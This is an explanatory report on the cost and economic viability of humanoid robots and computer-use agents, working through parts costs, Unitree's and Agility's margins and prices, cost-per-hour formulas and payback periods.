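# The cost and economic viability of humanoid robots and computer-use agents

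## What would it mean for a robot or a computer agent to be affordable?

A humanoid robot has a torso, two arms and usually two legs, and is meant to work in spaces designed for people. A computer-use agent is an AI model that completes tasks by reading a screen, clicking and typing. Humanoids are a form of embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical machine. Computer-use agents have no body, but whether either one is worth its cost depends on the same few quantities.

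One of the longest-running humanoid jobs is in a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, where the logistics company GXO handles goods for the clothing brand Spanx. Wheeled robots carry totes (plastic bins) to a transfer station, where Digit, a humanoid made by the US company Agility Robotics, detects the cart, lifts off the tote and sets it on a conveyor. *GXO Logistics putting Digit humanoid to test* (Crowe, 2023) describes this process in the first trial. Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes at the site by November 2025, according to Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (2025).

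A comparable office task is entering invoices in an accounting program. Microsoft's *Automate web and desktop apps with computer use (preview)* includes a sample task of this kind. The agent opens a web page that lists invoices, filters the list to the last 24 hours and opens an invoice as a PDF. It then opens an entry form in a second tab, fills it in from the PDF and submits it. Ordinary software could do the same job through an application programming interface (API), which lets programs exchange data directly. But many older systems have no API, and automations that follow a fixed sequence of clicks need repair whenever a screen changes. Microsoft's *New and improved computer using agents* gives both problems as reasons for using an agent that works through the screen.

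Vendors sell both humanoid robots and computer-use agents as replacements for hours of human work, physical for robots and desk-based for agents, so it makes sense to compare them. They differ in when the buyer pays. A buyer pays for most of a robot before it starts work, so every idle hour wastes money already spent. Microsoft charges for its agent by the step, so an idle agent costs almost nothing.

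### Price, cost per piece of work, and the best alternative

In everyday speech, an affordable machine is one with a low price. Some humanoids already meet that standard. Modern Robotics' *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) gives list prices from $4,900 for a small model by the Chinese maker Unitree to about $200,000 for Digit. Price matters to anyone who has to raise the money, but it doesn't measure how much work the machine will do. A robot with a low price is not a cheap way to move totes if it cannot lift a full one.

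A second measure is the cost of a finished piece of work, such as one tote placed on the conveyor or one invoice entered correctly. An expensive machine that works fast and for long hours can cost less per task than a cheap one that often stands idle or makes mistakes somebody has to fix.

Even a low cost per tote does not justify a purchase if another method costs less. An employer therefore needs a third comparison, with the best alternative, which may be a person or a simpler machine. Modern Robotics offers the rule of thumb that a specialised machine will almost always be cheaper, faster and more reliable than a humanoid for physical work that is identical every time.

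For desk work, *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow, 2026) compares different ways for an agent to do the same tasks with the same AI models. One version of the agent clicked through a web browser. Another wrote short commands that went straight to the program's API. On 207 tasks in ERPNext, a business program that handles invoices and other records, the browser version running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $6.49 a task and succeeded 81.6% of the time. The API version cost $0.72 a task and succeeded 76.8% of the time. The browser version costs more because the model has to process a large description or picture of the page at each step.

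Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.6, so the dollar amounts will become outdated. But the browser agent cost about two to eight times as much as the API agent across the full set of 729 tasks with each of the four models that Bechard and colleagues tested. The API agent did fail at some work the browser agent could do. For example, it never managed to use the ServiceNow feature that lets an administrator act temporarily as another user, which took the browser agent two clicks. Still, given the price gap, a browser agent that costs less than a clerk may be a poor purchase if the accounting program has a good API.

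### The general formula

A single formula puts a machine and a person on the same scale:

Cost per human-equivalent hour = (purchase price ÷ years of life + yearly running cost + yearly supervision) ÷ (hours worked per year × productivity ratio)

The part before the second division sign is the machine's annual cost, and the part after it is the number of hours a person would need to produce the same output. The productivity ratio is the machine's output per working hour divided by a person's at the same task, so a robot that moves half as many totes an hour as a person has a ratio of 0.5.

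A hypothetical machine costs $50,000, lasts five years, costs $5,000 a year to run and needs no supervision. It works 2,000 hours a year, about one full-time shift, at half a person's speed. With the purchase price spread over five years, its yearly cost is $10,000 + $5,000 = $15,000. It does the equivalent of 2,000 × 0.5 = 1,000 hours of human work a year, so each human-equivalent hour costs $15. If the machine works only 1,000 hours a year, its yearly cost stays the same but its output falls to 500 human-equivalent hours, which cost $30 each.

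| Change to the invented machine | Yearly cost | Human-equivalent hours a year | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $15,000 | 1,000 | $15 |
| Half the working hours | $15,000 | 500 | $30 |
| Half the purchase price | $10,000 | 1,000 | $10 |
| Full human speed | $15,000 | 2,000 | $7.50 |
| A $30-an-hour worker spends a quarter of the time supervising it | $30,000 | 1,000 | $30 |

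Halving the toy machine's price cuts its hourly cost by a third, while halving the hours it works doubles that cost. In practice the increase would be slightly smaller, since an idle machine uses less power and wears more slowly. Supervision affects the cost just as much. It includes interventions, in which a person steps in to correct or restart the machine, and teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance. If supervision takes a quarter of one worker's time, the toy machine is no longer cheaper than a $30-an-hour worker.

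The same numbers can be used to calculate the payback period, which is how long it takes for savings to equal the initial cost. Compared with a worker who costs $30 an hour, the machine in the first row replaces $30,000 of labour a year and costs $5,000 a year to run, so it recovers its initial $50,000 in two years. If it works half as many hours, it saves a net $10,000 a year and takes five years to recover that cost, by which time it is due for replacement.

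### What goes into the numbers

The bill of materials is the total cost of the parts in one machine. The purchase price also covers assembly, development, sales and profit. Analysts use the bill of materials to judge how far prices could eventually fall, but a buyer today pays the full purchase price and has further costs beyond it.

Total cost of ownership is everything the buyer pays over the machine's life: purchase, installation, software, maintenance, energy and supervision. *Models Matter* (2026), a robotics paper, gives a worked example for a single robot arm, which cost $30,000 with its gripper and controller. Mounting hardware, safety documentation and consumables brought the estimate to about $40,000. Tooling, cabling and a reserve for unexpected costs brought it to about $60,000, twice the price of the robot. Electricity added only about $800 over the arm's lifetime.

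The cost of a robot or computer agent should be compared with a worker's fully loaded wage, which is what an hour of the worker's time costs the employer, including benefits and taxes. In June 2026, private employers in the United States paid an average of $46.89 per hour worked, made up of $32.82 in wages and salaries and $14.07 in benefits, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026). Comparing a robot with wages and salaries alone would understate the employer's potential savings. But the national average is too high for many of the jobs in question. *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Chaddha and Minevich, 2026) reports that Agility uses $30 an hour as its fully loaded figure for a worker.

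Utilisation is the share of available hours in which a machine is doing useful work. High utilisation can make up for a slow pace. The arm in *Models Matter* produced in 24 hours about 75% of what a person produces in an eight-hour shift, so it worked at a quarter of human speed for three times as long. The owner gains from those extra hours only if there is work to do at night, so a warehouse that receives all its totes between eight and five cannot use them.

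A customer can also rent a robot instead of buying it, an arrangement called robots-as-a-service, for a regular fee that covers software and maintenance. GXO rents Digit this way, according to Robotics 24/7's *GXO signs multi-year agreement for use of humanoid robots from Agility Robotics*. In the formula, the fee replaces the purchase price and much of the running cost. Renting moves the risk of breakdown and early obsolescence to the supplier, but a customer on a flat monthly fee still pays for idle hours.

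Chaddha and Minevich point out that published figures for an hour of humanoid work range from $2 to more than $35, partly because the lowest figure leaves out the cost of the machine. The formula also assumes that the machine's work is as good as a person's. That assumption is weakest for a computer-use agent. A failed attempt may cost as much as a successful one, so the agent's cost calculation needs another term for failures.

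### What is possible and what is worth paying for

Much research on automation examines which tasks a machine could do. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), for instance, had experienced workers rate the output of language models on 12,078 examples of real job tasks, and counted a task as open to automation when the rating reached 7. These ratings don't show whether an employer would save money by automating the task.

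Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, tried to answer the second question for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They searched a US government database of occupations and picked out 414 tasks that a vision system might take over, such as checking products for defects. They surveyed people familiar with each task about how accurate the work had to be, then estimated what a system of that accuracy would cost to build, run and retrain over five years. They compared this cost, firm by firm, with the pay of the workers who spent time on the task.

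Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year. Checking whether ingredients have spoiled makes up about 6% of a baker's duties, so automating it would save about $14,000 a year, or roughly $65,000 over five years at the 5% discount rate they use. They estimate that the engineering work would cost $1,765,000 at the start and $242,840 a year for maintenance, or about $2.9 million over the same period. On these figures, a baking company would need about 220 bakers to cover the engineering, before paying for data or computing. The researchers call this break-even point the minimum viable scale.

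In US non-farm businesses, 36% of jobs included at least one task that computer vision might do, but only 8% included one that the employer would save money by automating. Measured by pay, 23% of the work exposed to computer vision was worth automating. With free data, free computing and a minimal engineering team, that share would rise only to 49%, because so many of these tasks are small parts of jobs in small firms. *The last mile problem in AI*, published by Brookings and written by members of the same team, puts the share at up to 88% if suppliers sold one system across a whole industry at competitive prices.

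The 23% figure is out of date. It is based on 2022 wages and 2023 cloud prices, and it assumes that each firm pays for its own six-month engineering project. Most of that project is unnecessary if a general-purpose model can already read images well enough for the task.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), by members of the same team, revises the method to let firms automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. This is often the cheapest choice because the last few points of accuracy cost the most. If every firm had to build its own systems, 10.8% of the pay for vision tasks would be worth automating, including 2.4 points from full automation. (The drop from 23% is due to the change of model and doesn't mean automation has become less attractive.) If firms in the same industry group shared systems, the share worth automating would be 96.7%.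 Even with sharing across the whole economy, the vision work worth automating would come to less than 4% of all US pay, since few jobs consist mainly of looking at things. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise attributes most of the variation in AI's advantage between tasks to scale.

Sharing development costs among customers does more to make computer-use agents affordable than it does for robots. A supplier can spread the cost of developing an agent over all its customers, and each new customer adds little cost beyond that of running the agent. A robot maker can also spread the cost of teaching a robot to handle totes, but every warehouse still needs its own machines.

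Some evidence suggests that cost matters less for software. Businesses that build on Anthropic's Claude models pay by the token, a unit of text or image data. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that computing and mathematical tasks cost these customers over 50% more than sales tasks, yet made up far more of the use. It concluded that businesses choose tasks mainly by what the model does well and how much value it adds. The data cover only tasks that businesses were already paying to have Claude do, so they cannot show how many other tasks businesses rejected because of the price.

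## What does a humanoid robot cost to build and to buy?

The cost of parts explains only some of the gap between a humanoid that sells for a few thousand dollars and one that sells for $200,000. Prices also depend on how many robots a company builds and how much profit it makes on each one.

### The parts of the machine

Actuators, the powered joints that move a robot, make up about half the cost of its parts. The shares below come from *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, published in 2026 by the consulting firm McKinsey. The last column applies them to Tesla's Optimus Gen 2 humanoid, whose parts cost an estimated $55,000.

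| Part | Share of the bill of materials | Cost in a robot with $55,000 of parts |
|---|---|---|
| Actuators | 40–60% | $22,000–33,000 |
| Sensors | 10–20% | $5,500–11,000 |
| Computers and controllers | 10–15% | $5,500–8,250 |
| Frame | 5–10% | $2,750–5,500 |
| Battery | 5–10% | $2,750–5,500 |

Wiring, cooling and other items make up the remaining 10–15%. Hands have no separate row because McKinsey normally counts their parts under actuators and sensors.

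A typical actuator combines an electric motor, a gearbox, a sensor that measures the joint's position and the electronics that control the motor. Small motors spin fast but produce little turning force. A knee must move slowly, with enough force to hold up the body, so the gearbox reduces the motor's speed and increases its turning force.

Motors are fairly easy to buy because factories already mass-produce similar ones for electric cars and consumer electronics. Gearboxes are harder to find. Many humanoids use a strain-wave gearbox, also called a harmonic drive, in which an oval plug turns inside a thin, flexible toothed ring and presses it against a rigid outer ring with slightly more teeth. Each turn of the plug shifts the flexible ring by only a tooth or two, so a small gearbox can slow the motor a great deal. It also leaves almost no looseness in the joint. The teeth must be very accurate,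 and McKinsey finds that only a few companies make these gearboxes. Adding capacity takes special tools and long testing. Planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a straight push, have even fewer suppliers.

A humanoid needs 20 to 40 main actuators, and no company sells a standard actuator for humanoids. Agility Robotics, for example, started with off-the-shelf motors for Digit but had to modify them heavily. Suppliers have little reason to build a production line for humanoid actuators while orders are small, and orders stay small partly because the actuators are expensive.

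Hands are expensive for similar reasons. Tesla's Optimus has 28 actuators in its body, and its third-generation hands add 50. A hand that can feel what it holds also needs touch sensors, which come mainly from start-ups and research groups that have not settled on a common design. *Understanding the Costs Behind Tesla's Humanoid Robot Optimus* (Miller, 2026) reports an estimate of about $9,500 for the hands of Optimus Gen 2, or 17% of its $55,000 bill of materials. The legs and related hardware cost about $21,000, so legs and hands together account for more than half the total.

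Unlike cameras and motors, force sensors don't benefit from mass production for other industries. A six-axis force/torque sensor measures pushing and twisting in three directions, which helps a robot control how hard it presses on something. Each one needs careful calibration, mostly by hand.

Most makers combine off-the-shelf computing modules, usually from Nvidia's Jetson series, with controllers from the car and factory-equipment industries. This hardware has to coordinate all the joints, often about a thousand times a second. The chips are available, but nobody sells a standard, safety-certified control unit, so each maker has to assemble its own.

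Published estimates of the battery's cost differ widely. Live in the Future's *Tesla Needs 43 Optimus Robots to Match One Model S Battery* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that the 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery in Optimus Gen 2 costs $300. That is about 0.5% of the cost of the robot's parts, a tenth of McKinsey's lowest share. It is also $130 per kilowatt-hour, close to the $110 that the same article gives for a Tesla car battery. Morgan Stanley therefore seems to have assumed car-industry prices, which a company ordering a few hundred custom batteries would be unlikely to get. Even at McKinsey's higher share, the battery costs far less than the joints.

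### Estimates of the whole machine

Goldman Sachs (2024) raised its forecast for humanoid sales in January 2024, citing a 40% fall in the bill of materials. It estimated that one robot cost $30,000 to manufacture for a simple model and $150,000 for the most advanced, down from $50,000 and $250,000 a year earlier. Its analysts had expected costs to fall by 15–20% a year. They attributed the larger drop to cheaper components, a wider choice of suppliers, and better design and manufacturing.

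McKinsey gives the same range, $30,000 to $150,000, for the bill of materials in 2026. Costs may still have fallen over the two years, because the range covers very different machines, and many of them could become a third cheaper without leaving it. The range is also too wide for a buyer to learn much from it about any particular robot.

Morgan Stanley estimated that parts for a humanoid cost about $46,000 in 2025 with Chinese suppliers and nearly $130,000 without them, according to the investment newsletter *Humanoid Buy #2* (Trader Joe, 2026). RoboHorizon's *The Real Humanoid Robot War Is Fought in the Supply Chain* (2026) gives almost identical figures for Optimus Gen 2, $46,000 and $131,000. By these estimates, avoiding Chinese suppliers nearly triples the cost of parts.

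China's advantage comes largely from electric cars, which use many of the same components. According to RoboHorizon, China makes 90% of the permanent magnets used in humanoids and 40% of the precision bearings and position sensors. These magnets let a small motor produce a lot of force. However, Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* reports that Chinese parts are still less precise, though suppliers are trying to close the gap with new designs, materials and manufacturing methods. The $46,000 robot saves money only if its cheaper parts are accurate and durable enough for the job.

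Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) reports a much higher Morgan Stanley estimate of what a humanoid costs today, roughly $200,000. That exceeds even the bank's estimate for parts sourced without Chinese suppliers, so it makes more sense as the price a customer pays than as a bill of materials.

### What buyers pay

Unitree sells its smallest humanoid for less than a fortieth of the price of Digit.

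| Robot | Type | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree R1 Air | Compact | From 29,900 yuan (about $4,300) | Yicai |
| Unitree G1 | Mid-sized | From 85,000 yuan (about $12,300) | Yicai |
| Models from outside China that Yicai calls comparable | Various | $30,000 to over $130,000 | Yicai |
| Agility Digit v5 | Full-size, industrial | About $200,000, plus about $20,000 for deployment | Sankar |

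The Unitree prices are starting prices in China, from Yicai's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai*. The Digit price comes from *Agility Robotics* (Sankar, 2026), an analysis of Agility's stock-market filing by a writer at the investment firm Dynamo.

The starting price of a humanoid robot covers only a basic machine. Unitree, for instance, treats dexterous hands as part of its separate components business, and a robot without them cannot do most of the work people do with their fingers. Unitree's customers paid an average of 167,600 yuan per humanoid in the first nine months of 2025, about twice the starting price of a G1, partly because some bought larger models as well as extra equipment.

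Compact robots also have less room for strong motors and large batteries, which limits how much they can lift and how long they can run. Digit v4, the version now used in warehouses, can carry 35 pounds (16 kg) and has an operating time of 16 hours, according to *Humanoid maker Agility Robotics to go public through SPAC merger* (Demaitre, 2026).

Safety is a problem even for expensive models. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility, told investors that safety was the biggest barrier to adoption. The company designed Digit v5 to work outside the fenced areas that separate robots from workers. If a cheap robot needs a fence, the buyer also has to pay for the fence and the floor space inside it.

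### Unitree's prices and costs

Most humanoid makers keep their production costs private. Unitree had to publish its accounts to list on the Shanghai stock exchange, so outsiders can calculate what it spends on each robot. It shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, the most of any company, according to its prospectus.

The calculation uses the gross margin, which is the share of sales revenue left after the direct costs of production:

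Production cost per robot = average price × (1 − gross margin)

According to the prospectus Unitree filed in March 2026, the company sold its humanoids in 2023 for an average of 593,400 yuan at a gross margin of 87.67%. The average production cost was therefore about 73,000 yuan (593,400 × 0.1233). In the first nine months of 2025, the average price was 167,600 yuan and the gross margin was 62.91%, which gives a production cost of about 62,000 yuan, or $9,000.

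| Period | Humanoids sold | Average price (yuan) | Gross margin | Production cost per robot (yuan) | Gross profit per robot (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 593,400 | 87.67% | 73,000 | 520,000 |
| 2024 | 410 | 260,700 | 68.44% | 82,000 | 178,000 |
| January–September 2025 | 3,551 | 167,600 | 62.91% | 62,000 | 105,000 |

From 2023 to 2025, Unitree's average price per robot fell by 72%, or about 426,000 yuan. The cost of producing each robot fell by only 15%, or about 11,000 yuan. The other 415,000 yuan of the price cut came out of Unitree's gross profit on each robot.

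Much of this reflects a change in what Unitree was selling. All five humanoids it sold in 2023 were H1s, a full-size model that few competitors could match at the time. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* puts the price of these H1s at nearly 600,000 yuan each. In May 2024 Unitree introduced the smaller G1, which soon became its main humanoid. The G1 costs less to make than the H1, sells for less and has a lower margin, so the shift pulled all three averages down. Unitree also cut its prices in 2025.

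With 410 sales, 2024 is a better starting point than 2023. Between 2024 and the first nine months of 2025, the average price fell by 36% and the cost of production by 24%. Measured in yuan, cheaper production accounts for about a fifth of the price drop. The mix of models was still changing, so even these figures don't show how much cheaper it became to make any one model.

Later figures suggest that costs kept falling. *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发* (郑, 2026), a report on Unitree's presentation to investors, gives revised humanoid margins of 69.26% for 2024 and 63.18% for all of 2025. Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* puts 2025 humanoid revenue at 868 million yuan. Dividing that by 5,500 robots gives an average price of about 158,000 yuan and, at the 2025 margin, a production cost of about 58,000 yuan. Both figures are approximate because a company can ship a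 robot in one year and record the sale in the next.

Unitree's costs are far below the analysts' estimates. Materials made up about 80% of its production costs across all products in the first nine months of 2025. If that share holds for humanoids, the parts for an average one cost about 50,000 yuan ($7,200), a quarter of the low end of Goldman Sachs's range.

The G1's smaller size explains some of the difference, but probably not all. Even the full-size H1s of 2023 cost only about $10,600 each to produce, although a batch of five is weak evidence.

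Unitree's other advantage is that it makes many of its own parts. Cheng reports in *What is the secret behind Unitree’s high gross margins?* that these include motors, gearboxes and hands, and that the company's humanoids and four-legged robots share joint drives, mechanical structures and battery systems. McKinsey cautions that a company making its own parts must bear all the manufacturing overhead. Unitree can spread that overhead across its four-legged robots as well as its humanoids. It sold 17,946 four-legged robots in the first nine months of 2025, about five for every humanoid.

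Unitree's assembly work is still mostly manual, according to its updated prospectus (宇树科技, *招股说明书*, 2026). At the end of 2025 the company's machinery had a book value of only 11.2 million yuan (about $1.6 million), against annual revenue of 1.7 billion yuan. It keeps its equipment costs down partly by buying custom parts and outsourcing some processing.

Unitree's 63% gross margin has to cover research, sales staff and administration as well as profit, but it leaves room for further price cuts even if parts don't get cheaper. Two other Chinese robot makers, UBTech and Dobot, have less room. Cheng gives overall gross margins of about 30% for UBTech and 43% for Dobot, though both sell a different mix of products from Unitree.

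### Digit's parts and price

Jennifer Hunter, Agility's chief financial and operating officer, put the bill of materials for the company's Digit v4 robot at $125,000 when it announced its plan to go public in June 2026, Demaitre reports. That is about 17 times the estimated cost of parts for an average Unitree humanoid.

Digit is a larger machine for heavier work, and Agility gets about 75% of its parts from within the United States. Digit's bill of materials is close to Morgan Stanley's estimate of about $130,000 for a humanoid without Chinese suppliers, though this may be partly a coincidence because the estimate describes a different robot. Agility also buys parts in much smaller quantities than Unitree. Sankar reports that Agility earned $1.55 million from robot sales in 2025, enough for seven or eight robots at about $200,000 each.

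It would be a mistake to set the $125,000 for parts against the $200,000 price, because they belong to different versions of Digit. For v5, Sankar gives a bill of materials of about $150,000 at launch. Subtracting that from the price leaves $50,000, or 25%, to cover assembly and all of Agility's other costs. (Unitree's 63% margin is what remains after paying for assembly as well as parts.)

The parts cost is probably higher because Agility wants v5 to do more, and added capability can raise the total even when individual parts are getting cheaper. Demaitre gives a lifting capacity of 50 pounds, up from 35, and a reach of 7.2 feet, up from 5.5.

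Customers have paid about $200,000 per robot, but for very few robots. Sankar found one order in the filing, for five robots at $210,000 each. The buyer was an investor in Agility, so the order is limited evidence of what an independent customer would pay.

Even at that price, Agility lost money on what it sold. Its cost of goods sold in 2025, which includes parts, labour, factory overhead and deployment, was two and a half times its net sales of $1.8 million.

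## What does an hour of humanoid work cost?

Published estimates for an hour of humanoid work run from $2 to more than $50. Most of the gap comes from what each estimate includes and assumes. Some leave out the price of the machine, some assume it works day and night, and some describe robots that nobody expects to sell for years. Many also don't account for how much the robot gets done in an hour.

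### The $2 estimate

The lowest figure, about $2 an hour, is a projection from *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), a study by the German consulting firm Roland Berger. It is the operating cost for advanced humanoids that cost $20,000 to $30,000 each, a price range the study lists for 2035. The firm's web summary, *Humanoid robots* (2026), says that humanoids have very few productive uses today.

Later reports disagree about what the $2 covers. Chaddha and Minevich write that it includes energy, software, network costs and scheduled maintenance, but not buying or leasing the machine. Rojas (2026), in *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor*, adds depreciation to that list but also excludes the purchase. Those two claims contradict each other, because depreciation is the purchase price spread over the machine's life.

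The study supports neither list. It doesn't break down the $2, mention depreciation or give the number of working hours. The best evidence of what the $2 covers is Roland Berger's press release, *Labor for 2 dollars per hour* (2026), which calls it "running costs" that humanoids could reach in the future. Running costs normally exclude the purchase price of the machine, so the $2 is most likely the cost of operating a robot that the customer has already paid for.

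Including the purchase price would not change the projection much if the robot really cost $25,000. Spread over a five-year life, that is $5,000 a year, or $2.50 an hour at 2,000 hours a year and about $0.80 at 6,000 hours. The total would then be $3 to $4.50 an hour, still far below wages in a rich country.

Maintenance is a bigger reason to doubt a running cost of $2 an hour. Roland Berger's study reports that advanced robotic hands last less than a year in high-volume use. The hands of Tesla's Optimus Gen 2 cost an estimated $9,500, so replacing them once a year would add about $1.60 an hour for a robot that works 6,000 hours a year. A $2 running cost therefore requires hands that are much cheaper or much more durable.

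The investment bank William Blair is more cautious about a robot at the same future price. Its paper *The sub 10 dollar hourly wage* suggests that operating costs could drop below $10 an hour by the early 2030s if the cost of a humanoid falls from $100,000 to between $20,000 and $30,000.

### The estimates of $10 to $12 and above $35

Chaddha and Minevich attribute an estimate of $10 to $12 an hour to JPMorgan, without saying which costs it includes. In their own example, a $90,000 robot that works 2,000 hours a year for five years costs $9 an hour for the hardware, and maintenance and other expenses might bring the total to $12.

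These costs are per hour of robot time. JPMorgan also estimates that it currently takes about two humanoids to match one worker, so its $10 to $12 per robot hour becomes $20 to $24 per human-equivalent hour.

Chaddha and Minevich cite the figure of more than $35 from reports on early industrial deployments, without a breakdown. They attribute the high cost to low utilisation and extensive human supervision. Both could improve as customers gain experience, but for now they raise what customers pay.

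### What Agility plans to charge

Agility Robotics has published enough detail for outsiders to calculate the hourly cost of its Digit v5 robot. The prices appear in the S-4 it filed with the US securities regulator in September 2026, ahead of its merger. *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026) describes two pricing plans.

A customer who buys a Digit pays about $200,000 for the robot, $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Over the five-year life that Agility assumes, this comes to:

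$200,000 + $20,000 + (5 × $36,000) = $400,000, or $80,000 a year

A customer who rents pays $8,500 a month, which includes software and maintenance, and a $25,000 deployment fee. Over the same five years:

(60 × $8,500) + $25,000 = $535,000, or $107,000 a year

Neither total depends on how much the robot works, so the cost per hour falls steadily as the hours rise.

| Schedule | Hours a year | Cost per hour if bought | Cost per hour if rented |
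|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours a week, 50 weeks | 2,000 | $40 | $54 |
| 40 hours a week, 52 weeks | 2,080 | $38 | $51 |
| 80 hours a week, 50 weeks | 4,000 | $20 | $27 |
| 120 hours a week, 52 weeks | 6,240 | $13 | $17 |

Agility compares Digit with a worker whose fully loaded wage is $30.50 an hour. Dividing the yearly cost by that wage gives the number of hours at which the robot and the worker cost the same:

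Buying: $80,000 ÷ $30.50 = 2,623 hours a year, or about 50 hours a week

Renting: $107,000 ÷ $30.50 = 3,508 hours a year, or about 67 hours a week

A warehouse that runs a single 40-hour shift would therefore pay more for Digit than for a worker, whether it buys or rents the robot. One that runs Digit for two full shifts would pay less either way, provided Digit works as fast as a person. Rojas points out that Agility hasn't published how many totes Digit moves in an hour. If it works at half a person's speed, the break-even points double to about 101 hours a week for a buyer and 135 for a renter. The renter's figure is above the 120-hour maximum that Agility plans for.

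Renting costs $135,000 more over five years, but it can still be the better choice for a customer who doesn't expect to keep the robot that long. After three years, buying has cost $328,000 and renting $331,000, so the two plans cost almost the same at that point. Before then renting is cheaper, and afterwards buying is. (This ignores interest and whatever a used Digit might sell for.)

A five-year life is far from certain. Sankar found Agility wrote $2.8 million off the value of its equipment in 2025. Most of that equipment is robots working at customer sites, and Sankar suspects the write-off was for older Digits that didn't last five years. If a purchased Digit v5 lasted only three years, it would cost about $109,000 a year and have to work 69 hours a week to match the $30.50 hourly wage.

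### From $51 to $2 with the same robot

Digit's numbers can reproduce almost the whole range of published estimates. Besides the prices, Sankar gives Agility's expected costs: about $150,000 for each robot's parts, $15,000 to deliver and install it, and $15,000 a year to service it. Agility aims to cut the cost of parts to $30,000 once it builds 10,000 robots a year. Each row below makes one change to the row above.

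| Change | Yearly cost | Hours a year | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent a Digit for one 40-hour shift | $107,000 | 2,080 | $51.44 |
| Buy it instead | $80,000 | 2,080 | $38.46 |
| Run it 120 hours a week | $80,000 | 6,240 | $12.82 |
| Count Agility's costs instead of its prices | $48,000 | 6,240 | $7.69 |
| Cut the parts to $30,000 | $24,000 | 6,240 | $3.85 |
| Leave out the parts and installation | $15,000 | 6,240 | $2.40 |

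The rows include costs close to the figure for early deployments, JPMorgan's $10 to $12, and Roland Berger's $2. These figures can therefore all be roughly right about similar machines, though the match doesn't prove that the analysts reasoned this way. The robot does the same work in every row. The largest single saving, about $26 an hour, comes from tripling its working hours.

Only the first three rows show prices Agility proposes to charge. The fourth and fifth leave out assembly, research and profit, so no company could sell robots at those costs for long.

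### Fraunhofer's estimates for German factories

Agility has an interest in making Digit look affordable, but estimates are also available from Fraunhofer IPA, a German research institute for manufacturing. Its *Leitfaden Wirtschaftlichkeit Humanoider Roboter* (2026), a guide to the economics of humanoids, simulates three jobs and estimates what a humanoid would cost in each if a factory invested in 2028. The investment covers the robot, its hands or grippers, the surrounding system and the engineering needed to teach the robot the job.

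| Job | Investment | Cost per robot hour | Cost per human-equivalent hour | Worker's cost per hour | Payback period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying boxes to production lines | €190,400 | €21.84 | €43.68 | €33 | Not within 5 years |
| Picking parts for orders | €195,500 | €21.76 | €43.52 | €33 | Not within 5 years |
| Assembling a gearbox | €290,000 | €32.23 | €64.46 | €40 | 3.9 years |

The hourly costs are consistent with a robot that works one shift a day, about 1,900 hours a year. The human-equivalent figures are twice as high because Fraunhofer IPA assumes the robot gets half as much done as a person.

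Most of the money goes to the system and the engineering. The guide simulates box-carrying with Unitree's G1, which sells from about $12,300 in China, but budgets €160,000 for hardware and commissioning and €30,400 for engineering. A low list price for the robot would therefore save this buyer little.

Gearbox assembly has the highest hourly cost, well above the worker's, but it is the only job that pays for itself, because the robot works through the night. The robot takes 135 seconds per gearbox, compared with 50 for a person, so it needs about 20 hours to build the 540 gearboxes that a person builds in one shift. This spreads the same investment over far more hours and reduces the cost per human-equivalent hour from €64 to about €34, below the worker's €40.

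All these estimates are probably too low for a first installation, because they assume that nobody has to supervise the robot. According to the guide, supervision and teleoperation will be necessary at the start. The estimates also assume that a humanoid's output is 50% of a person's, but the guide puts present output at 10% to 50%, depending on the job. At 10%, the box-carrying robot would cost €218 per human-equivalent hour.

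### Agility's 1.1-year payback

Agility tells investors that a customer could recover the price of a Digit in about 1.1 years. Huxiu's *一台人形机器人，到底要工作多久才能回本？* (2026), an article on how long a humanoid must work to pay for itself, traces the calculation. Agility assumes that Digit works 120 hours a week and that each hour replaces an hour of labour at $30.50:

120 × 52 × $30.50 = $190,320 of labour a year

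$200,000 ÷ $190,320 = 1.05 years, which Agility gives as about 1.1

The calculation leaves out the deployment fee and the $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, although both are in Agility's own price list. Including them raises the initial cost to $220,000 and cuts the yearly saving to $154,320. The payback period is then 1.4 years, which would still make the robot an excellent investment. The result depends much more on how long and how fast the robot works than on these added costs.

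| Assumptions | Initial cost | Labour replaced per year | Yearly costs | Payback period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agility's calculation | $200,000 | $190,320 | Not counted | 1.1 years |
| All fees included | $220,000 | $190,320 | $36,000 | 1.4 years |
| All fees, and supervision for a quarter of the robot's hours | $220,000 | $190,320 | $83,580 | 2.1 years |
| All fees, half a person's speed | $220,000 | $95,160 | $36,000 | 3.7 years |
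| All fees, one 40-hour shift a week | $220,000 | $63,440 | $36,000 | 8.0 years |
| All fees, one 40-hour shift a week, half a person's speed | $220,000 | $31,720 | $36,000 | Never |

A robot working a single shift, 40 hours a week, replaces $63,440 of labour a year. After the $36,000 yearly fee, the customer saves $27,440 a year, so recovering the $220,000 takes about 8 years, three years longer than the robot is supposed to last. If the robot also works at half speed, it replaces only $31,720 of labour a year, which is less than the fee, so the customer would lose money even if the robot were free.

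Small problems also add up. A robot that works 120 hours a week at half speed and needs supervision for a quarter of that time saves only $11,580 a year, so it takes 19 years to pay for itself.

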